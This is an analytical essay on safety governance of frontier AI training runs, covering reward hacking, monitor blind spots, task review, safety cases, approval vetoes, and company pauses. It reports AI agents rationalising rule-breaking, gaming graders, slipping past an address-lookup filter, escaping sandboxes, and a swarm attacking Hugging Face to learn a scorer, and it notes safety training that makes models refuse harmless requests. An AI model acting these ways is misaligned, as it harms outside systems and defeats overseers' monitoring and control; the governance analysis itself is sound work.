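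A separate experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. For 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued in their reasoning that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same RL. One model described a makeshift knife as "just a small weapon". A monitor that looks only for an admission of wrongdoing could miss such excuses.

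A developer can measure the decline by taking cheats that the strict grader has confirmed and calculating the share that the model discloses in its reasoning. If that share falls from 80% at one checkpoint to 40% at the next, a lack of alerts from the monitor is no longer good evidence that the model is behaving well.

### A large set of tasks or one that people can review

Developers want a large and varied set of RL tasks because a model trained on a few kinds may learn tricks that work only on those. Anthropic also found that more varied safety training reduced misconduct. But every new kind of task brings a new grader, and people cannot inspect them all closely. Spending 15 minutes on each of 100,000 tasks would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of one person's work.

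Checking a random sample of tasks is a good way to estimate how many are exploitable, but it removes few of them. If 1% of the 100,000 tasks are exploitable, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. On average it will include three, and removing those leaves 997 in the training set.

Developers can check more tasks by reviewing the parts that tasks share. If 100,000 tasks come from 200 templates, each with its own grader, one reviewer could spend a full day on each template and finish in less than a year. This would find faults that a template's tasks share, such as a test file the model can edit. It would miss a wrong expected answer in a single task, so developers would still need automatic checks for those errors.

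Cheating grows fastest on hard tasks, so reviewers should first read the successful attempts on tasks that the model had long failed and then suddenly began to pass. This review will be slow because many of the successes will be legitimate, and it will miss cheats that spread gradually on easy tasks.

A developer can also begin with the reviewed tasks and add the others in batches, comparing scores from the leaky and strict graders after each batch. If the gap between the scores widens, the developer has to return to the checkpoint from before the batch and repeat the training without it, because the model has already learned from it. Smaller batches therefore waste less computation when one turns out to be bad.

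## Deciding whether a training run may start or continue

Forecasts, task reviews and checkpoint tests can prevent a dangerous run only if someone has the authority to refuse it and a sound basis for deciding. In several hazardous industries, that basis is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

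### The parts of a safety case

A safety case begins with a top claim about an outcome, such as "this run will not harm anyone outside the company". A claim such as "we followed our testing procedure" would not be enough, because a developer can follow a procedure and still produce a dangerous model. The developer breaks the top claim into sub-claims that together imply it, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence is sufficient. The developer also states the assumptions on which the argument depends and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after mitigation.

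*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for offering a trillion-parameter model to anyone with a free account. The top claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model is incapable of causing serious harm, supported by sub-claims that it lacks specific dangerous abilities. The evidence includes test results, expert opinion on which abilities would be dangerous, and a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The case leaves a margin for a year of better prompting and tools, and for some further training. If the model improves beyond that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

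Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can no longer rely on an argument from inability and has to show that the safeguards hold or that the model will not use the ability to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to show this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

A safety case covers one system, whereas policies like Anthropic's and OpenAI's cover a whole company. A safety case can cite such a policy, but it also has to justify the policy, for example by explaining why a model just below a capability threshold is safe enough.

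### From nuclear plants to language models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The practice also spread through petrochemicals, transport and aviation. Previously, companies mainly had to show that a design followed fixed rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively.

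Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit AI because fixed rules would soon be outdated, while a safety case lets the developer choose methods that fit the system. Writing the argument down also makes its weak steps easier to find. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although most practitioners believe they do, and that some critics think safety cases create false confidence.

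Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, support using safety cases for AI but argue that AI researchers have adopted the term without most of the method. In established industries, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Most proposed safety cases for AI start when the model is finished and rely on tests that found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also run tests, such as simulated bird strikes, but these are one step among many, and the engineers can also point to the design decisions that make an accident unlikely.

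For a language model, Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover what the developer did during pretraining and post-training to limit a hazard such as weapons knowledge. They warn that without this history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They also oppose a separate case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the hazards at the next.

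A safety case that covers the whole development process would support safety-by-design, because a developer that has to explain its early choices has a reason to make them carefully. But developers of language models have to rely mainly on testing, so even this kind of safety case would consist largely of test results.

### OpenAI's conditions for a reinforcement learning run

Buhl and colleagues used public release as their main example. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to training and argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines therefore describe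 practices OpenAI was beginning to adopt, and a run that follows them does not necessarily have a safety case in the engineering sense.

The documentation has to cover alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, the developer shows that the tasks and graders do not reward misconduct, and that the model's good behaviour does not depend on recognising the tests. Containment means keeping the model inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants staff to use versions of the model from the run itself to attack the sandbox, the systems around it and every service the model could reach. Monitoring has to catch known kinds of misconduct, alert a person and stop the run before harm occurs.

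Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) gives a detailed account of the approval process:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent, which looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
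4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.
5. If staff discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they immediately activate a plan to pause every run it affects.

The developer should also be able to roll a model back to an earlier version. According to IT之家, the senior leaders responsible for a run are held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and for the response to any incident. OpenAI wants to give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case, and auditors enough access to check that it is valid.

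Under the September guidelines, one refusal is enough to stop a run. This veto is a stronger check than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, can approve or reject its recommendations. thezvi would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

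The written dissent addresses a common complaint about safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, believes that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue that a run is safe will tend to look for facts that support the argument. A colleague assigned to argue the opposite can correct for this, but only if criticizing does not put their own position at risk.

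In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who believe they were fired for their safety advocacy. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI replied that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't establish who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, employees asked to write a dissent might now be more careful about what they put in it.

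The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The September guidelines do not apply to pretraining. A model takes no actions during pretraining, so less can go wrong during the run. But pretraining creates much of the ability that later safeguards have to contain, so a developer that puts mitigation ahead of scaling also needs to decide whether a pretraining run may start or continue.

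### Reviews between research, internal use and release

The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 separate three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The main protection differs between stages because the model's access differs. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment and no longer connects its frontier-model training environments to the live internet. During internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. External deployment adds the risk of misuse by the public, and any remaining misalignment affects far more people.

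Developers cannot assume that a safety case for one stage still holds at the next. If the argument for a training run is that the model cannot reach the internet, that argument fails once an employee connects the model. Keeping the model offline may also have prevented staff from seeing how it behaves with internet access.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing tests had not captured. The company suspended access, used the failures to build new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The small number of users helped, and a review before internal deployment could require every model to begin with a period of restricted use.

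These reviews cover an earlier stage of development than OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for regulators. The framework applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

### How Anthropic and Google differ

Anthropic's closest equivalent is the risk report, which its current policy requires every three to six months. According to thezvi, each report describes the overall risk from the company's models, including threat models, evidence, mitigations and reviews of past decisions. Anthropic says it will work towards comprehensive public review by outsiders. Its 2025 policy had asked for something closer to a safety case on misalignment. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes that policy as calling for "an affirmative case" that identifies the most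 immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

Google DeepMind's framework uses the term "safety case". A blog post by the marketing agency Winsome Marketing quotes the framework's requirement for "safety case reviews prior to external launches" when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

| | Document | When it is due | Who decides |
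|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety case for an RL run | Before the run starts or continues | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
| Anthropic | Risk report on its models | Every three to six months | For major capability advances: senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Safety case review | Before an external launch, once a model reaches a critical level | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, approve the response plan |

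Only OpenAI's document is tied to a training run. Anthropic's report can reveal dangers that build up across several models, which a case for a single run might miss. But a 100-day run could start just after one report and end before the next. Google's pre-launch review happens after training ends.

### A decision point for an invented run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on programming tasks for a million episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task inside a sandbox. The top claim is that the run will not affect any system outside the research environment. The developer counts every attempt to leave the sandbox as a serious incident, even if it fails, because, as thezvi rightly says, a blocked attempt is also a warning. The developer has tested the starting model in 3,000 independent episodes and seen no such incident.

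If the true incident rate is p per episode, the chance of 3,000 clean tests is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

Over a million episodes, that rate would produce about 1,000 incidents. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but the tests cannot rule out one this high. To reduce the bound to one expected incident for the whole run, the developer would need about three million clean tests, three times the number of episodes in the run.

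The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If staff ran 300 tasks ten times each, and the model did nearly the same thing each time it repeated a task, they would learn little more than from 300 tests, and the bound would be about 1%, or 10,000 incidents. Even with independent tests, the bound applies only to the model as it was before the run, and the run is meant to change the model.

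More tests of this kind would not be enough, so the case also needs evidence about the systems around the model:

| Sub-claim | Evidence before the run | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to leave the sandbox | 3,000 test episodes without an attempt | 0.1% of episodes |
| Attempts rarely succeed | 300 varied attacks by staff and by the strongest available model, all unsuccessful | 1% of attempts |
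| The developer can stop an escape before it does harm | 300 staged escapes, all detected and stopped | 1% of escapes |

Multiplying the three bounds gives 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 harmful escapes over the run. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that all three hold is at least 85%. The estimate of 0.1 is far below 1,000 incidents, but the approvers should ask how the failures could be connected before accepting the multiplication.

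One reason for doubt is that escape attempts may not be independent. A 1% success rate could mean that about ten of 1,000 attempts succeed by different routes, or that there is a 1% chance of a single gap that lets all 1,000 through. RL makes the second possibility more plausible, because a model that scores higher by using a gap will learn to use it again.

The safeguards may also fail together, for example if one configuration error both opens a way out for the model and disconnects the monitor. The automatic stop can also fail when the monitor works. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, citing Fortune, reports that on 20 September 2026 OpenAI's monitoring detected that an agent in training had contacted an outside service, but the automatic stop failed and engineers had to end the run by hand. The staged escapes therefore need to test the whole sequence, from the alert to the model stopping,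 on the same systems the run will use.

A colleague writing the dissent might notice that every staged escape used a route the security team already knew. The training team could then ask people who haven't seen the list of known routes to find others. If that isn't possible, it should record, in terms the approvers can understand, the residual risk that the model may find an unknown route and use it in a way the monitor doesn't recognise.

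The approvers could still allow part of the run. In 50,000 episodes, a 0.1% rate would produce 50 escape attempts instead of 1,000. Suppose the monitor catches at least 90% of attempts and finds none in these episodes. The upper bound on the rate then falls to 3/(0.9 × 50,000), or about 0.007%, corresponding to at most about 63 expected attempts in the remaining 950,000 episodes. This assumes that the model keeps behaving as it has so far, so the approvers would set further decision points and require the run to pause after any escape attempt.

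### A developer that approves its own case

All the approvers in OpenAI's guidelines belong to the company that wants the run to go ahead. In Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, argues that AI companies operate with "far less redundancy and rigor" than the nuclear or aviation industry. Buhl and colleagues defend having the developer write the case because it has the most expertise on its own system. That is a good reason, but it doesn't justify having the developer judge the case too. Buhl and colleagues recommend independent review, and note that AI companies and regulators still need to build the capacity for it.

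OpenAI has made a start. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will work with its internal models and records. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will examine four claims, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's intentions.
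- Demanding tests do not make the model attempt subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

These are sub-claims of the kind a safety case needs, and outside organisations will test them. METR will search OpenAI's largest RL run to date for misconduct that the company's own tests missed. Its findings will come too late to inform the decision to start that run, but they can inform the decision about the next run. Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors' access varies by evaluation and can include source code, training data and monitoring systems.

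Critics consider the access too narrow. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says nobody has access to the internal Slack and only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

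OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are reasonable for publishing a report, but they do not give Apollo a say in whether a training run goes ahead. Without a veto, Apollo depends on the approvers or the public taking its findings seriously.

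### Risks that nobody listed

A safety case can include only the risks its writers thought of. thezvi still worries that OpenAI's guidelines list risks in this way, and doubts that following all of the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The failures OpenAI discovered during internal use in July support his concern, because none of its existing tests covered them.

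Containment is a partial answer because a sandbox that cuts the model off from outside systems can block harmful actions that nobody predicted. But the team has to find every way out of the sandbox, and it may miss some. OpenAI's September incident happened because the model found a route that the company had overlooked. Pausing when something unexpected happens offers further protection, as long as the first surprise is not itself a disaster.

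A more radical objection is that outsiders should not have to bear any of this risk. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, says OpenAI assumes its RL must take place and tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a developer should first guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that any difficulty this creates for doing good RL is the developer's problem.

No number of clean tests can provide such a guarantee, since the upper bound never reaches zero. thezvi would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did pay, but says unlimited or catastrophic damage would be a different matter. This distinction is sensible but requires the developer to show in advance that the possible damage is limited. Heelan is right that the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it, and compensating them afterwards does not change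 that.

A developer can come closer to his guarantee by disconnecting the training environment from the internet, as The Insider reports OpenAI did when it resumed training on 1 October. The model then cannot practise on live websites, and it first connects to the real internet when the company's employees begin to use it.

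## When developers paused, delayed or went ahead

Conditions for a training run matter only if the developer will delay the run when it has not met them. In the best-known delays before 2026, developers held back models they had already trained. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each worked on safety after scaling but before public release. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it, according to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it.

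### Shorter tests and two delayed releases

The time for testing then shrank. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's newest models had only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient. Both articles relied mostly on unnamed sources. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. A test of a few days would miss such abilities unless automation had made the search far faster.

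Anthropic faced similar pressure in February 2025. Shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due to launch, safety staff warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that the model might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing a funding round. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg, Anthropic spent almost a week on further tests, concluded that the model was less capable than staff had feared, and released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful, though the delay was no longer than the week OpenAI reportedly spent testing GPT-4o.

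Amodei disclosed a much longer delay in October 2026, while answering a critic on X. He wrote that Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February but initially gave it only to a few partners, for work on cyber defence. Anthropic opened the model to the public in June, once the safeguards were ready, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). This was a substantial concession, but it also means that the safeguards were not ready until about four months after training ended. Restricting access wasn't a complete substitute for them either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, says an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

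### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its incident report.

METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast comes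 from a competitor's chief executive, but OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, which is reason enough for concern.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then added monitoring that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes and automatically pause the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in RL training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. The immediate reason was that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

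OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, until 28 August. Smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI began giving selected customers access to Astra on 3 September, six days after starting the large run. The pause delayed scaling by weeks and began after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

### Anthropic's summer pause

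In mid-August Anthropic still insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had by then broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The tests involved running the models without their normal cyber safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

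Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its previous work. Such criteria are better than a fixed end date because a team cannot just wait for the pause to end. But they governed when staff could return to their previous work and were not a published test for restarting the risky RL environments.

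Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a tool that stops a task when a model seems to be trying to escape, Fortune reported. These guards are sensible, but Anthropic strengthened them only after its models had reached real targets. Axios noted that both companies were pausing or slowing some of their work, but "neither is stopping".

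### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's new controls did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, 23 days after the company started its largest run, an agent in training got past a filter on internet address lookups and contacted an outside chatbot, and the automatic stop failed.

By 25 September OpenAI had announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. This pause was broader than the August one because it also covered tests and internal use. Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, said the 20 September incident triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

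The Insider reports that training restarted on 1 October with the training environment disconnected from the internet, so the training pause lasted at most 11 days. It is unclear from this date when OpenAI lifted its restrictions on evaluation and other uses of the models with tools. Disconnecting the environment is a stronger measure than improving the filter because it removes the route the agent had used, and OpenAI could have done it before the incident.

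OpenAI acted at an earlier point on the path to harm when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did poorly in alignment tests. The decision became public on 28 September. In this case, the tests helped decide whether to release a finished model. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, rarely cheated in Gray Swan's independent tests, but cheating on tests is a different problem from overstepping an instruction.

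### A delay before pretraining

All these pauses affected RL, testing or release. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This is the clearest recent case of a developer postponing the largest stage of training.

Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, according to Daily Sabah. It had reassigned dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, was moving over 100 more, and was setting up highly restricted computing clusters. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

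Amodei said that no incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The timing partly supports him. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights. The company had therefore decided on the delay before METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace and before Anthropic said it had crossed its threshold for automated research. But it had spent the summer dealing with its models' break-ins, so "proactive" describes this run more accurately than the company's wider security work.

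Anthropic will delay the start of the run further if its safety work has not made enough progress by January, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Anthropic decides how much progress is enough. The company's jailbreak-finding method took about seven and a half months to build, roughly five times as long as the six-week delay. A delay that short suits finishing security work already in progress better than developing a new alignment method.

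Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. The blog's author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is reasonable evidence of a delay, but not of its exact length or of whether the safeguards were good enough afterwards. Outside evaluators, including METR, might be able to check the schedule because Anthropic has given them access that it describes as employee-like, though thezvi doubts that developers are giving evaluators all the access they promised.

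### The separate hold on releases

Some headlines reported the pretraining delay as a six-week delay in releasing a model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) does this in its headline and opening, but the passages it quotes from Amodei's essay describe separate decisions about pretraining and release.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has no stated end date. He also wrote that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls.

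The word "recently" places the start of the hold on releases before 30 November, when the essay appeared. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, so the hold either began after 9 November or did not cover those updates. The essay is evidence that Anthropic delayed some launches, but not that the company stopped releasing advanced models throughout the autumn.

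### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

Limits on internal deployment matter because Anthropic uses its own models to develop their successors. METR studied this practice from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The baseline is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though news reports often describe it as the pace a year earlier.

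METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with considerable uncertainty. On a simple split, if the pace doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Staff mostly described the models as assistants, with little fully autonomous research.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in messier work. The baseline period may also have been unusually slow. Employees said in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR gave those answers very little weight. People's quick estimates of their own productivity are poor evidence about a whole company. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers must also rely heavily on METR's judgement.

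The acceleration is easier to see when unreleased models are included. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue there was one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. A pause in public releases can therefore make progress look slower to outsiders while stronger models continue to help the developer's researchers.

We can't tell from METR's figure whether the pauses worked, because it compares roughly a year of progress with the preceding 19 months, and the pauses covered only part of that year. But it does show that a six-week pause now means losing more progress than it used to. At the old pace, Anthropic would have needed 12 weeks to make the improvement it now makes in six. The safety team gets no more done in those six weeks than before, unless AI has sped up its work too.

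### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic's other new measure is a waiting period for this use of models in research. After training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in capabilities research. Staff may use it immediately for safety work, including alignment and security. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the period may get longer. He recommends that legislation require 60 to 90 days.

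Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days.

Even that overstates how much the rule slows research, because the previous model can keep helping during the wait. If the new model would make research r times as fast as it is with the old one, the time lost per generation is

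14 × (1 − 1/r) days

For a 20% improvement, r is 1.2 and the loss is 2.3 days, so six generations with a 20% improvement each would lose only 14 days in total. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the loss is 7 days.

The better argument for the rule is that it gives staff two weeks to examine a model before it influences its successor. A model that deliberately inserted flaws into training code, for instance, could do lasting damage in its first days of use. But the rule doesn't require staff to obtain any particular result in those two weeks. A stronger version would keep the model out of capabilities research until it had passed stated tests. It would also need someone to check which jobs used the model, since one experiment can improve both safety and capability, and Anthropic decides how to classify it.

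### Developers that kept releasing

Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models that autumn, between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that reposts other people's articles. Google was among the companies that had reported, since July, models taking unplanned or prohibited actions during tests. Its safeguards may have been ready, so the releases do not prove that it skipped mitigation, but they do mean that Anthropic's restraint did not lead to a general halt.

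OpenAI and Anthropic also continued with some products while they paused other work, so the comparison below separates what each measure stopped from what it allowed.

| Case | Trigger | Stopped | Continued | Condition for going on | Mitigation and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class model, February to June 2026 | Unfinished cyber safeguards | General release | Use by selected partners | Safeguards ready | Before general release, after training |
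| OpenAI, August | Possible Critical cyber ability, after the Hugging Face attack | Some RL for two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Smaller runs and tests | Evidence on behaviour and safeguards | After the attack, before the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins during tests | Higher-risk RL environments and external cyber tests | Other model development | Exit criteria for reassigned teams | After harm |
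| OpenAI, September | Agent reached an outside service | Training, tests and tool use for the strongest models | Work outside the pause | Confidence in additional safeguards | After the incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor alignment results | Planned October release | Work on later models | No public standard | Before release, after training |
| Anthropic's next model, November to January | Need for better security and alignment | Start of pretraining | Existing models and safety work | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Before this run |
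| Anthropic's hold on releases, autumn | Weak misuse classifiers | General release of new frontier models | Limited internal use | Better classifiers | Before release, after training |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Risk of runaway self-improvement | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | Safety work; older models in all research | 14 days elapsed | Before that use |
| Google, autumn | None reported | No reported halt | Four Gemini 4 releases | None reported | Cannot be judged from the release dates |

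None of these measures follows strict ordering. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is much closer to strict ordering. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

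The Mythos delay, the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's hold on releases fit conditional ordering at the point of release. In each case the developer kept a model from the public because it or its safeguards had fallen short. OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run applied a similar condition to training, and OpenAI's framework had named the Critical level beforehand. But OpenAI imposed the hold after an attack, when Astra might already have reached that level, so it was partly a repair. Anthropic's summer pause and OpenAI's September pause were more clearly repairs, since both followed containment failures.

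The pretraining delay comes closest to putting mitigation ahead of scaling, but Anthropic has not tied it to a published capability level with matching safeguards. It fits parallel ordering better, because Anthropic is giving safety work time to catch up and will decide for itself when that work has caught up. The 14-day rule also creates a gap between advances, but it sets no safety level that must be reached before the next one.

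The evidence is strongest for the Hugging Face attack, which the victim disclosed and METR investigated. Outsiders know when and why the pauses happened mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic could make its January decision easier to check by giving its embedded evaluators the original schedule, the security and alignment targets, and the computing records that show when pretraining begins.

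## What the ordering costs a company

Besides losing weeks, a company that puts mitigation ahead of scaling may end up with a model that is less capable or refuses harmless requests. It also uses computing power for monitoring and takes skilled engineers off the next model. Some of these drawbacks are small, and developers have greatly reduced others with practice.

### What safety training does to ability

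The safety tax is the loss of capability, speed or money that a mitigation causes. Researchers usually use the term, or the older "alignment tax", for the loss of capability alone, which they measure by giving the same tests to a model with and without the mitigation.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic put a long prompt of helpful, honest and harmless conversations before test questions. Small models did worse with the prompt, but the loss mostly disappeared in the largest ones. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer loss when they used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the resulting model, but its scores fell on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation.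 Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage recovered much of the loss.

These early models did not reason at length before answering. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a finished reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. It became safer but less accurate on reasoning tests. Accuracy fell much more when the training examples contained only a short refusal than when they included reasoning about the request. Short examples may teach a model to stop reasoning early, even on harmless problems.

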